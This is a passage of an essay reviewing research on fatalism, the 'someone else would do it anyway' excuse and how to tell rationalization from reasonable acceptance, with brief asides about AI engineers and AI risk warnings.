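A second experiment in Malawi, reported in *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2020), had a similar result, but the explanation is less clear. The researchers gave adults aged 45 and over information about mortality risks, since people in poor countries are often too pessimistic about their own survival. A year later, those who had received it were less likely to have risky sex and had invested more in farming. Perhaps they took better care of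 themselves because they now expected to live longer. But they had also come to expect people with HIV to live longer, which would make a potential partner more likely to be infected and give them a reason for caution unrelated to their own life expectancy.

### Telling people that a pandemic is unstoppable

In a COVID-19 survey experiment that Kerwin cites, Akesson and colleagues (2022) led people to think the virus was more contagious, which made them less willing to keep their distance from others. The formula allows this perverse effect. However, Kerwin's model predicts that only people with high estimates of the risk should respond this way, and the researchers did not find that pattern. They also measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they did it.

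Hayes and Clerk varied what people read about the prospects of stopping the virus. On 27 March 2020, they recruited 1,025 Americans online and analysed data from 851 of them. Some read an essay whose writer called the virus unstoppable and said he would rather let it run its course. Others read one whose writer argued that social distancing was working in China and South Korea and would buy time for a vaccine. Both essays opened with the same alarming paragraph about an invisible killer that had already killed more than 25,000 people. A third group read nothing.

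People who read the fatalistic essay scored slightly higher on a scale of fatalism about COVID-19 than people who read nothing (d = 0.17, where d is the difference in standard deviations), and those who read the optimistic essay scored slightly lower (d = −0.22). The optimistic essay also increased support for measures such as distancing and lockdowns (d = 0.21), but the fatalistic essay had no effect on support (d = 0.00).

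The last result does not fit well with the idea that fatalistic messages stop people from acting. Hayes and Clerk emphasize that more fatalistic people supported the measures much less, with a correlation of −.78. But the fatalism scale included statements such as "Social distancing is NOT a good way to fight covid-19", which is close to asking whether people support social distancing, so a strong correlation is unsurprising.

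Perhaps the fatalistic essay was too weak to change what people intended to do. Participants were not very fatalistic to begin with, averaging 2.58 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a single essay from a stranger may have had little influence compared with everything they had heard from the news and their own doctors. Many also seem to have seen a difference between having little control and having no reason to try. They were close to neutral on whether forces they could not influence controlled the spread of the virus (4.06), but they mostly rejected the statement that there was no point in even trying to stop it (2.43).

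The study also suggests why fatalism might appeal to people. More fatalistic participants were more depressed but less fearful, and Hayes and Clerk argue that letting go of an outcome can relieve the strain of trying to control it. They cite work by Lifshin and colleagues suggesting that people may even want to feel helpless against the virus, because feeling helpless reduces their anxiety and justifies doing nothing. Fatalism would then be a kind of rationalization too, though people would be excusing their own inaction without coming to see the pandemic as any better.

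Because fatalists feel less fear, fear is also a poor measure of how concerned people are about a risk. Someone who has stopped struggling against a danger may feel calm about it while still judging it likely and severe. A researcher who asked only how afraid people were could mistake this resignation for confidence.

### Climate fatalism

The most data on fatalism and action comes from surveys about climate change. *Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) analysed two cross-national surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it, while people who believed it was unstoppable were less likely on both counts. The strength of the relationship between seeing danger and acting also varied with whether people believed climate change was unstoppable.

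These surveys cover far more people and places than any experiment on the subject, but they can't show that fatalism reduces action. Someone who doesn't want to give up her car may find it convenient to believe that giving it up would be useless. Distrust of government could also make people both think climate change is unstoppable and refuse to pay taxes to stop it.

Some evidence suggests that distrust contributes to fatalism. *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition* reports on a panel of citizens who learned about cutting greenhouse gas emissions over a series of meetings. Many grew more pessimistic about reaching net zero as they learned more about what it would take. The researchers think a key reason may be that participants did not trust the state to take the necessary steps and believed that nobody else could. They did not have enough data to test the link between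 knowledge and pessimism statistically. If their explanation is right, some people become fatalistic because they understand the obstacles rather well, and telling them more about the problem won't help unless they also see someone able to solve it.

### Does alarm paralyse people?

Climate doomism is the belief that it is too late to avoid catastrophe. Its critics often assume that it stops people from acting. The commentary *I have no future*, for instance, claims that doomism undermines action by producing despair. This is plausible, but the commentary does not test it.

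Gloomy messages about climate change spur action in some cases and not in others, researchers conclude in Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action*. They discuss a global study that tested 11 ways of encouraging people to respond to climate change. The study had 59,440 participants in 63 countries, enough to detect even slight effects. All 11 approaches had small effects. None got people to do more of an effortful task that paid for planting trees, and several got them to do less. Since the other approaches also failed to increase effort on this task, the failure of the gloomy approach is not by itself a sign that people were paralysed.

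The effect of an alarming message also depends on whether the alarm is about the danger or about the chances of preventing it. The optimistic essay in Hayes and Clerk's experiment began by saying that the disease would probably kill hundreds of thousands more people, and it still increased support for distancing. Mayer and Smith likewise found that people who saw more danger in climate change did more about it. In both studies, people seemed able to take a frightening problem seriously as long as they thought they could do something about it.

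Better tests are under way. *Wired to fail?* describes an experiment planned for spring 2026 in which some people read that evolution has left humans unable to deal with distant threats, others read about successful climate campaigns, and the rest read an unrelated text. The researchers then measure fatalism, among other things. Bilén's *Climate Doom and Policy Support* is a registered survey experiment on how Americans see the long-term effects of climate change, due to finish in January 2027. If researchers also asked participants how bad they expected the effects to be, such studies could show whether a gloomy message makes people give up, makes them less worried, or both.

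### Warnings of near-certain catastrophe

A warning might also make the future seem less worth investing in, and so discourage people from preventing a catastrophe. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) makes this argument with an economic model. People put less weight on benefits they may not live to enjoy. In the model, those who care about their descendants can partly make up for the risk of their own death by having children, but not for the risk of human extinction. If the population is constant and humanity has a chance M of dying out each year, a benefit t years from now counts (1 − M)ᵗ times as much as the same benefit today.

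If the annual risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 95 per cent of its value, compared with about 36 per cent if the risk is 2 per cent. A society that came to believe the higher figure would have less reason to make sacrifices for the distant future, and Growiec and Prettner argue that this includes sacrifices to prevent extinction.

They allow one exception, for measures that people believe would succeed in lowering the risk. This is a very large exception, since hardly anyone would propose a measure to prevent extinction without believing that it might work. But the effect remains even then. In the model, an annual risk of M gives an expected future of 1/M years. Halving an annual risk of 1 per cent raises this from 100 years to 200, while halving a risk of 20 per cent raises it only from 5 to 10. The extra five years may be well worth having, but if every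 year is equally good, they add less value than the extra hundred.

This follows only if the danger returns every year, as in the repeated-exposure formula. Suppose instead that humanity faces a single dangerous event and will be safe if it survives. Lowering the risk from 90 per cent to 80 then adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, the same as lowering it from 20 per cent to 10. So whether a high risk is a reason to do less depends partly on whether the danger would end once humanity had survived it. The model also describes what people would do if they weighed costs and benefits consistently, and Growiec and Prettner offer no data on whether anyone does.

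These results give some reason to be careful with claims that a catastrophe is almost certain. Someone who hears that advanced AI has a 95 per cent chance of destroying humanity might work harder to stop it, or might conclude that nothing she could do would lower the risk much. In the second case, the warning would have made her less ready to act, even if she fully believed it and dreaded the outcome more than before. To judge whether giving up was reasonable, she would need to know what could lower the risk and by how much.

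## The excuse that someone else would do it anyway

Fatalists stop trying to prevent an outcome, but some people go further and help bring it about, arguing that someone else would if they refused. In October 2016, some British members of parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia after allegations that exported weapons had been used to commit war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then Foreign Secretary, replied that other Western countries would happily supply the arms. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) cites his reply as an example of what economists call the replacement logic. This logic becomes a replacement excuse when people use it to make doing harm seem acceptable.

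Someone who uses this excuse may still think the harm is likely and terrible, but feel less responsible for it. An engineer could say in a survey that her project is dangerous and then go back to working on it, as some AI scientists have done. Like some fatalists, she only needs to believe that refusing on her own would be useless, not that the outcome is inevitable.

People seem to apply the same reasoning to others. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2023) reports three experiments that varied how many replacements a person had and how likely each was to be available. Participants held the person more responsible when that person would have been harder to replace. Wu and Gerstenberg conclude that people consider both what happened and what could have happened when they judge responsibility.

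### How much refusing would prevent

Suppose that taking part in something would cause an amount of harm H, and that if one person refuses, a substitute will do the same thing with probability r. By refusing, she prevents an expected

(1 − r) × H.

If a boss tells a manager to dump waste that will injure 1,000 people, and the chance that a colleague would dump it instead is 0.90, the manager prevents 100 injuries on average by refusing. If the chance is 0.99, he prevents 10. Most of us would describe both chances as "almost certain" and would struggle to say which was right, but a manager who mistakes 0.90 for 0.99 will think refusing is a tenth as effective as it is. Mistaking 0.50 for 0.59, an error of the same size, would make refusing look only 18 per cent less effective.

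The probability r also depends on how many people are willing to act as substitutes. If ten people could do a job, and each would independently accept it with probability 0.37, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or about 0.99. If five of the ten rule it out on principle, the chance falls to about 0.90. Each of those five might have thought her own refusal pointless, but together they raise the chance that the next person's refusal prevents the job from being done from about 0.01 to about 0.10.

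The formula assumes that the substitute would do exactly as much harm. If he would do a different amount, Hₛ, refusing prevents an expected

H − r × Hₛ.

Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that someone else will take a harmful job if one person refuses it. If the substitute would do the same harm, refusing reduces the expected harm by 1 per cent. If he would do 5 per cent more harm, refusing increases the expected harm by about 4 per cent, and if he would do 5 per cent less, refusing reduces it by about 6 per cent. When a substitute is almost certain, how much harm he would do can therefore matter more than the exact chance of finding one. Delay also matters, since a company that needs six months to fill the post may do less harm in total or give a regulator time to act.

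A refusal can also influence other people. The manager's colleagues may ask why he refused, or find it easier to refuse themselves. If he agrees, they may take this as a sign that dumping waste is normal. Across three experiments, *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) found that people assigned more responsibility to those who could influence others, and more still to those who knew they had this influence. A senior researcher who is as easy to replace as a junior one may still have more reason to refuse, because more people will notice.

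### Glover's argument and the replies to it

The philosopher Glover (1975) examined the argument that someone else would do it anyway in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He observed that most of us are reluctant to take this argument seriously, yet it is very hard to challenge, especially for people who think the rightness of an act depends mainly or entirely on its consequences. He also distinguished it from other arguments that one person's contribution doesn't matter.

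One such excuse is that the contribution is too small to notice. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes his description of the bandits leaving "pleased to have done no harm", since nobody can notice the loss of one bean. But the villagers are just as hungry as they were the week before. Glover's solution was a principle of divisibility. If it takes a hundred acts to produce a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm.

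Kagan (2011) considers acts that have bad results if enough people do them, although it seems to make no difference whether any one person does. He argues that there is usually some chance that one person's act will trigger the harm. If a shop orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever it has sold 25, a customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so on average she is responsible for one. But if the shop throws away unsold chickens and never changes its order, her purchase may have almost no effect.

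Neither reply addresses cases where someone else would step in. A bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans on the plates, but if another bandit takes his place, the villagers still lose them. Someone who cares only about consequences must then accept that refusing achieves little, unless it has side effects. Glover thought it often does. For example, he argued that people who act independently help to create a climate with less social pressure and less reverence for the powerful.

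People can also easily undervalue a small chance of preventing a large harm. A 1 per cent chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people saves 10,000 lives in expectation, but 1 per cent still sounds negligible. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, lists "size illusions" of this sort among the points students should know.

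Other philosophers reply that consequences are not all that matters. Two years before Glover's paper, Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. By the formula, he should accept and work slowly. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest convictions as just one more item to add up, as if it made no difference that he would be the one developing the weapons. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide Enron's losses, said of himself that if he had stopped, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it", any more than it would excuse murder. Likewise, if two gunmen are each ready to shoot a man, and each would do it if the other didn't, we still think someone is to blame for his death.

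The course notes from Pomona College also describe Glover's practical worry that if people learned the argument is sometimes sound, they would use bad versions of it to rationalize terrible behaviour. He therefore thought it might be better to keep the argument secret. His worry rests partly on the psychological assumption that people do more harm when they have this argument available, which researchers can test.

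### Mice and markets

In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech reported an experiment in which people in Bonn could earn money by letting a mouse die. Participants watched a video of mice being gassed. Some then chose alone between receiving €10 and saving a healthy young mouse. Others entered a market, where a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. About 46 per cent of those who decided alone chose the money. In the market with one buyer and one seller, 72.2 per cent of sellers accepted €10 or less, and in a larger market 75.9 per cent did. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, partly because traders share the guilt and see others trading.

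Without the experiment, all the mice would have died, because a laboratory had bred them for research and no longer needed them. Participants learned this only afterwards. Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013) argues that the researchers were themselves sharing guilt with other scientists who kill mice. If that is permissible, then sharing guilt is a general human tendency and not peculiar to markets.

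A more damaging criticism is that people who decided alone did so once, whereas traders had ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller would accept in any of them. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition in an experiment in Zurich. Participants who took the money cancelled a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's surgery, rather than killing a mouse. The table gives the percentage who were willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

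| | One round | Ten rounds, lowest price | Ten rounds, median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Trading in a market | 41.8 | 74.5 | 56.6 |

Comparing one round alone with ten rounds in a market reproduced the original result almost exactly. But when the number of rounds was the same, the market made no significant difference. Much of the increase over ten rounds came from people who were willing to sell cheaply in some rounds but not in others. Bartling and colleagues suggest that these people may have treated a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another.

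Even if Falk and Szech's original conclusion had held up, it would have provided little evidence about the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. In a market with one buyer and one seller, either could save the mouse by refusing to trade, so neither could truthfully say that someone else would have killed it.

### Groups in which nobody feels decisive

Falk and colleagues tested the excuse more directly. They had 124 people each choose between receiving €10 and saving one mouse, as before. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, without seeing what the others did. Each group had eight mice, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. Everyone who took the money got €10, whatever the others chose.

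Of those deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups (p = .04). The difference in choices was fairly modest, but all the mice in the group condition died.

The excuse was nearly true in this case. If people in groups had taken the money only as often as people deciding alone, the chance that a person's seven companions would all refuse would have been 0.54⁷, or 1.3 per cent. Refusing would then have saved about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. People in groups took the money more often, so the chance was only about 0.2 per cent, and the average saving about a sixtieth of a mouse. By acting as if refusing were useless, people made it even less useful for one another, although all eight mice would have lived if all eight people had refused.

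Participants underestimated how easily others would replace them, even though exaggerating this would have given them an excuse to take the money. Half of them put the chance that everyone else would refuse at more than about 10 per cent. Those who thought the chance was lower were more likely to take the money (a rank correlation of −.54), though people who wanted the money may have assumed that others did too. In a second experiment, 87 spectators with nothing to gain made similar estimates, which suggests that self-interest did not distort the participants' estimates much.

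The second experiment offered people a choice between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money. Others decided in groups of eight, where one selfish choice again cancelled all the donations, and 58.3 per cent of them kept it (p = .004). When the groups learned the result and chose again, the figure rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among those deciding alone.

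In another version, the members of each group chose one after another and knew what earlier members had done. Once someone had cancelled the donation, later members could no longer help the charity, and about 95 per cent of them took the money in the first round. Of the people who went first, only 43.3 per cent took the money in the first round, close to the figure for people deciding alone, but 76.7 per cent did in the second. Before the second round, most of those who had refused at first had seen a later member of their group cancel the donation anyway.

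These results show that people do more harm when they believe that refusing won't help, but not that they are deceiving themselves. Falk and colleagues present a model in which people simply weigh the money against the expected harm, and it fits most of the choices. Some participants may also have thought it unfair to go home with nothing while others in the group made €10 from the deaths of the same mice. But about 18 per cent of those who were certain that refusing would save no mice refused anyway, perhaps because, like Williams's George, they didn't want to do it themselves.

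### Does a norm against the act remove the excuse?

If people use the excuse mainly to feel better about themselves, it should work less well where everyone agrees that the act is wrong. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, a 2017 working paper by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, reports this pattern. Participants did not use the excuse when the selfish act was immoral according to a social norm. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. In the version published under the same title in 2023, Bartling and Özdemir more cautiously describe their data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse.

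The caution seems wise, because a later experiment found that people used the excuse despite a norm against trading. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In the first two versions, traders were limited to one unit and three units respectively, so a trader who held back reduced the total. In the third, any trader could supply the whole market, so holding back achieved nothing. In the first two versions, 16 and 32 per cent of people tried to make the least profitable trades, which earned traders very little compared with what the charity lost. In the third, 83 per cent did, although people considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three.

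This experiment also provides better evidence that beliefs about substitutes cause the behaviour. Before one of the trades, Ziegler and colleagues told some participants about an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 traders had been active at that point, and told others about a session in which none had. The first group traded more.

It isn't clear why the norm mattered in one study but not in the other. Perhaps people are less likely to follow a norm when they watch others break it round after round, as they could in these markets.

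Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tested whether giving people the excuse changes their choices. They asked 2,369 Germans to choose between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey with much lower emissions. Some read that the flight would take off anyway and that someone else might take their seat. In preliminary results, these people chose the flight 5.5 percentage points more often than people who read nothing extra. The excuse had a similar but less certain effect on the choice of a T-shirt, and none on the choice of apples. A different excuse, that the seat might go to waste, raised the share of people choosing the flight by 12.1 points.

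Nobody in this study travelled. A randomly chosen fifth of participants had one of their choices carried out. If it was the flight, they received €25, and if it was the train, the researchers paid for a reduction in carbon emissions. Nobody else could take the €25 or cancel that payment. The excuse may have been true of a seat on a plane, but it was false of the choice's only real consequence, and it still had an effect. Participants may have answered as if they were booking a trip, but the result suggests that the excuse can sway people even when refusing would help.

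This is close to what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement. In his account, people normally refrain from harm partly because they would condemn themselves for it, but they can switch off this self-condemnation without giving up their moral standards. They may describe the harm in mild terms, play down its consequences, blame the victims, shift responsibility onto their superiors, or spread it across a group. The replacement excuse resembles the last two. The traders who thought trading was wrong and did it anyway fit Bandura's description well. However, someone who correctly calculates that refusing would save a sixtieth of a mouse has no need to disengage, so taking the money doesn't by itself show moral disengagement.

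### When being replaceable is a good reason

Being replaceable is a real reason to take part when someone else would almost certainly step in and do at least as much harm just as soon, and refusing would influence nobody. Even then, it only concerns what refusing would achieve, and someone who thinks taking part is wrong in itself may still refuse. A soldier in a firing squad may have little effect on whether the prisoner dies, but may reasonably not want to be one of the people who shot him.

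The claim that someone else would do it anyway is more likely to be an excuse when the person making it has never tried to find out how probable that is. An engineer who says her company would replace her within a week could look at how long its last few vacancies stayed open and how good the new hires were. She should also ask who would refuse along with her, since the probability that others would do the work may be 0.99 if one person resigns and much lower if fifty resign at once.

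If someone equally able would take her place, most of the benefits of her work would also happen without her, so she can't consistently say that the harm would happen anyway but take credit for the medical breakthroughs. She may think a replacement would be more careless. That can be a good reason to stay, but it means she isn't fully replaceable, and she would need to point to something she has made safer that the next person wouldn't have.

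Someone who really regrets that her refusal would be useless has a reason to support rules that bind everyone, because a rule would stop the substitutes too. People may not draw this conclusion, however. In an experiment by Holzmann (2026), participants whose restraint another consumer could undo then voted on a carbon price that would have applied to everyone. Their support was no higher than other people's under any of three ways of spending the revenue, and it was five percentage points lower when the money would go into the general state budget.

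## How to tell rationalization from reasonable acceptance

Someone who can't prevent an outcome may be wise to stop minding it. Nobody thinks an adult is fooling herself because she no longer wishes she could fly. But Aesop's fox seems to have made a mistake when he called the grapes sour after failing to reach them.

### What the fox got wrong

Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that adjust to what is available. He contrasted them with character planning, in which a person who knows her options are limited deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. The fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes without planning to or noticing the change. Elster thought adaptive preferences were a problem for the utilitarian view that it is right to satisfy people's desires. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him frustrates no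 desire, even though he would have been better off with them.

It is hard to say what separates rationalization from reasonable acceptance. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) points out that the difference can't simply be that rationalization is unconscious, because hunger and tiredness also arise without planning and nobody thinks worse of them. It also isn't enough for a desire to fit a person's deeper wishes about what to want. He discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who was brought up to want to be obedient and suppresses her reluctance to wash the dishes. Her wish to be obedient may itself have adapted to a society that offers independent women very little.

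Colburn argues that an adaptive preference lasts only while the person who holds it doesn't see what explains it. The fox can't keep believing the grapes are sour once he realizes he believes it only because he can't reach them. But someone who has deliberately learned to do without grapes can know exactly why she did so and still keep her new preference.

### The Stoic case for wanting what one can have

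The Stoics recommended extensive character planning. In *The Handbook*, Epictetus separates what is in our power, such as our opinions and desires, from what is not, such as our property and reputation. He warns that anyone who wants things that depend on other people will often be disappointed, and that whoever can grant or refuse those things becomes her master. He therefore advises people not to demand that events happen as they wish, but to "wish them to happen as they do happen".

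Breakey defends a milder version of this view in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*. People who drop a hopeless desire avoid disappointment, worry and the discomfort of wanting, and can put their effort into something else. He thinks this can also make them freer, even when they do it without much deliberation, as when someone tells herself to get over a former lover.

Breakey argues that the Stoics tried to change things, but found their satisfaction in acting well rather than in succeeding. A campaigner can likewise work hard against a law without making her happiness depend on the result. This is Breakey's reply to the objection that almost everything in politics depends on other people, so a citizen who followed Epictetus strictly could not even want a bad law repealed.

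The objection that people often don't know what they can change is harder to answer. *Overly convenient clusters*, a forum post about the fable, suggests that the fox might have reached the grapes with a ladder, and that deciding he didn't want them made it easier to conclude that he couldn't reach them. Someone who accepts an outcome too early may never find out whether she could have stopped it.

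### Feeling better about a harm without thinking it smaller

Breakey distinguishes between ceasing to want something and coming to believe that it is bad. In a society that keeps women out of most jobs, a woman may reasonably stop wanting a career. If she also concludes that careers are wrong for all women, including her daughters, she makes the same mistake as the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Her lack of opportunity is a reason to change what she wants, but it isn't evidence about what would be good for anyone else.

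The same distinction applies when people come to accept something unwelcome. Suppose a man learns that an airport will build a new runway near his village, and at first he is furious and sleeps badly. A year later he has stopped brooding and taken up the cello, but his risk concern hasn't changed. He still expects night flights to wake his children about three times a week, and he still thinks this will be bad for them. He has insulated their bedroom and signed a petition for a night curfew.

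If he had instead persuaded himself that the planes would hardly ever wake the children, he might have felt just as calm, but he wouldn't have insulated the bedroom. This is why changing one's estimate of a harm is usually worse than changing one's feelings about it. Changing one's feelings can also do damage, since a person who feels calm may stop trying to reduce the harm.

Kay and colleagues' tuition experiment can't separate rationalization from reasonable acceptance. Students who rated a likely rise as less undesirable may have expected it to harm them less, or may have expected the same harm and minded it less. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, raise a similar doubt about an experiment in which students were given a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered a swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. That would be an error if they wrongly judged it to be the better gift,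 but they may have just grown attached to it, which is not an error.

A strict Stoic might reject the distinction and say that he was correcting his estimate of the harm, since Epictetus argues that death itself is not terrible, only our opinion of it. Even if this is a good way to view one's own life, it is a poor reason to impose a harm on others. The man may decide that his own lost sleep doesn't matter, but he can't decide this for his neighbours. Breakey similarly thinks we should respect people's adapted preferences about what happens to them, but that these preferences are a bad guide to what other people should get. If an AI engineer accepts a risk to her own life, that doesn't make the risk acceptable for everyone else.

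### Can rationalization be useful?

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman defends even unplanned rationalization. He argues that instinct, habit and social norms drive much of what people do and often contain information that people don't consciously have. In Fiji, for example, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants. The women mostly obey simply because it is the custom. If a woman explains her behaviour by deciding that the seafood must be dangerous, she has invented a reason she didn't act on. But her new belief is mostly true, and she can use it to work out that she shouldn't feed the seafood to sick people either.

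In a commentary published with the article, Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel raise what seems to be the strongest objection, that Cushman overlooks the scope and costs of rationalization. People rationalize hopes and opinions as well as actions, and often no useful instinct or custom lies behind them. Cushman accepts that rationalizing a mistaken action would spread the mistake to a person's beliefs. He mentions people who think a horse is more likely to win once they have bet on it, although placing a bet gives them no information about the horse.

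His argument is weaker still for outcomes that people merely expect. The man near the airport has done nothing that could reveal hidden knowledge about runways. Harmful customs have had generations to die out, whereas a new technology has no such record. But Cushman also notes that people can learn from what others do. A woman in Fiji might see her neighbours avoiding shellfish and conclude that they know something she doesn't. People who come to like an expected outcome may sometimes be reasoning the same way.

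### When expected adoption is evidence of merit

If informed people are about to adopt something, that can be a good reason to think better of it. How much it should change someone's mind depends on how much less likely those people would be to adopt it if it were bad. Laurin and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that people were reasoning this way by comparing an American phone ban with an Indian one.

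Suppose the man near the airport thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the runway would do more good than harm, and inspectors then approve it. By Bayes' rule,

chance it is good, given approval = g / (g + b),

where g is the chance that the inspectors would approve a good runway and b is the chance that they would approve a bad one.

| Inspectors | Approve a good runway (g) | Approve a bad runway (b) | Chance it is good, given approval |
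|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and independent | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Eager to please the government | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Under orders to approve most runways | 80% | 80% | 50% |

He can also learn something before the decision. If the inspectors are careful and a leaked draft suggests they are 90 per cent likely to approve the runway, he should raise his estimate that it is good to about 74 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). But if approval is 90 per cent likely because the government has told the inspectors to approve the runway whatever its merits, his estimate should stay at 50 per cent. The perceived likelihood is the same in both cases, but it is a reason to like the runway more only in the first.

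The inference becomes circular when the expectation depends on the judgement it is supposed to support. The man might expect approval because he thinks the runway is a good idea, and then count the expected approval as another reason to think so. Groups can do this too, as when airlines reserve landing slots because they expect the inspectors to approve the runway, and the inspectors approve it because so many airlines have reserved slots. If three careful panels approved the runway independently, he could be over 98 per cent confident that it was good, but if two of them just copied the first, he should be only 80 per cent confident, as he would be after one approval.

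He should also ask what the people adopting it care about. An airline's support for the runway is fairly good evidence that it would make money, but poor evidence about how well children would sleep. Similarly, if every AI company is building more capable systems partly because it expects the others to, the number of companies doing so adds little evidence that the systems will be good for the world.

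### Does the judgement change when only the likelihood changes?

One way to check for rationalization is to see whether someone's view of an outcome changed when its likelihood changed for reasons unrelated to its merits. Suppose the government was choosing between two sites for a runway, and the chance of it picking the one near a man's village rose from 40 to 90 per cent because a landowner at the other site refused to sell. The man used to expect the planes to wake his children three times a week, and now he expects once. If he has learned nothing new about noise or flight times, the landowner's refusal has probably affected his estimate, even though it has no bearing on how often the planes would wake them. He can also imagine that the landowner agrees to sell after all. If he would then go back to expecting three times a week, that is further evidence of rationalization.

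The question should be about a specific harm rather than his overall feelings about the runway, because someone who has sensibly stopped minding it would also report different feelings than before.

This test is limited mainly because likelihood rarely changes alone. The airport may have published a noise study in the same month, for example. People are also bad at knowing what changed their minds. Cushman cites a large body of research suggesting that they usually infer the causes of their behaviour rather than observe them. And if Colburn is right that the real explanation has to stay hidden, the man may sincerely deny that the odds influenced him. We would learn more if he admitted it, and admitting it might be enough to undo the belief. An experiment that randomly varies the odds avoids most of these problems, but the man can't use it to find out whether he has rationalized.

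### Would the opposite outcome earn the same praise?

Another check is to imagine that the opposite outcome has become certain. The man now says the village will be better off with the runway because it will bring jobs. Suppose the government cancelled it for good. If he would then say the village was better off without it, because peace and quiet matter more than jobs, his ranking depends on what he expects to get. Merely finding something good to say about each outcome would not show this, since both may have real advantages.

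Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers asked them to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred what they had, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service. Some may have had good reasons to prefer their current service, such as having already bought a generator, but it would be quite a coincidence if most people in both groups already had the service that suited them best.

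Bostrom and Ord's own reversal test uses a different question. People who think that raising some quantity would be bad are asked whether lowering it would be bad too. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present level happens to be better than those just above and below it, since most levels are not. In the airport example, someone who opposes both more flights and fewer would need such an explanation. He might have a good one, for example that any change would disrupt people who bought homes on the basis of the current noise.

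To deal with such transition costs, they add a double reversal test. In their example, poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe gene therapy would raise it just enough to compensate. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison starts to clear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than at the start. Bostrom and Ord argue that if nobody would add more poison to prevent this, people should not object to raising intelligence in the first place.

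The reversal test is designed to identify people who favour things as they are, whereas imagining the opposite outcome identifies people who favour whatever is coming. A villager who opposes every change to the airport might fail the reversal test but pass the other one. Clarke (2016) also argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognize, and that defenders of the status quo have another way to answer it.

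The forum post *reversal tests in argument and debate* describes a looser version, which is to ask whether one would accept the same argument from the other side. An executive who says that people should welcome advanced AI because nobody can stop it could ask himself whether he would welcome a ban on building it if the ban were certain to pass. If he wouldn't, inevitability isn't his real reason for welcoming AI.

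Imagining the opposite outcome has two serious limits. People may not know how they would react, as Gilbert and Ebert's students failed to predict that they would grow fonder of a print they couldn't exchange. The test also misses biases that don't depend on likelihood. The airport's owner would probably praise the runway whether or not anyone was going to build it, so he would pass the test despite his bias.

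### Did the reasons come first?

A third check is to find out when the reasons appeared. Suppose the man wrote to the council two years ago, when the runway seemed unlikely. If his letter said that the runway would bring jobs but that the noise mattered more, the jobs are not a new excuse. If he never mentioned jobs until the runway was nearly certain, and has learned nothing new about them, he has more reason to suspect that he is rationalizing.

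He should check the letter rather than rely on his memory, since people may misremember their old opinions as easily as Laurin's Ontario smokers seem to have misremembered their smoking. Even a good record can mislead him, because he may have known about the jobs all along and only started to give them more weight when the runway became likely. On the other hand, people often have little reason to study a plan until it looks likely, so a late reason may come from honest research. The date of a reason is a clue to why he believes what he does, but he still has to find out whether the runway would bring jobs.

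### Do such exercises reduce the bias?

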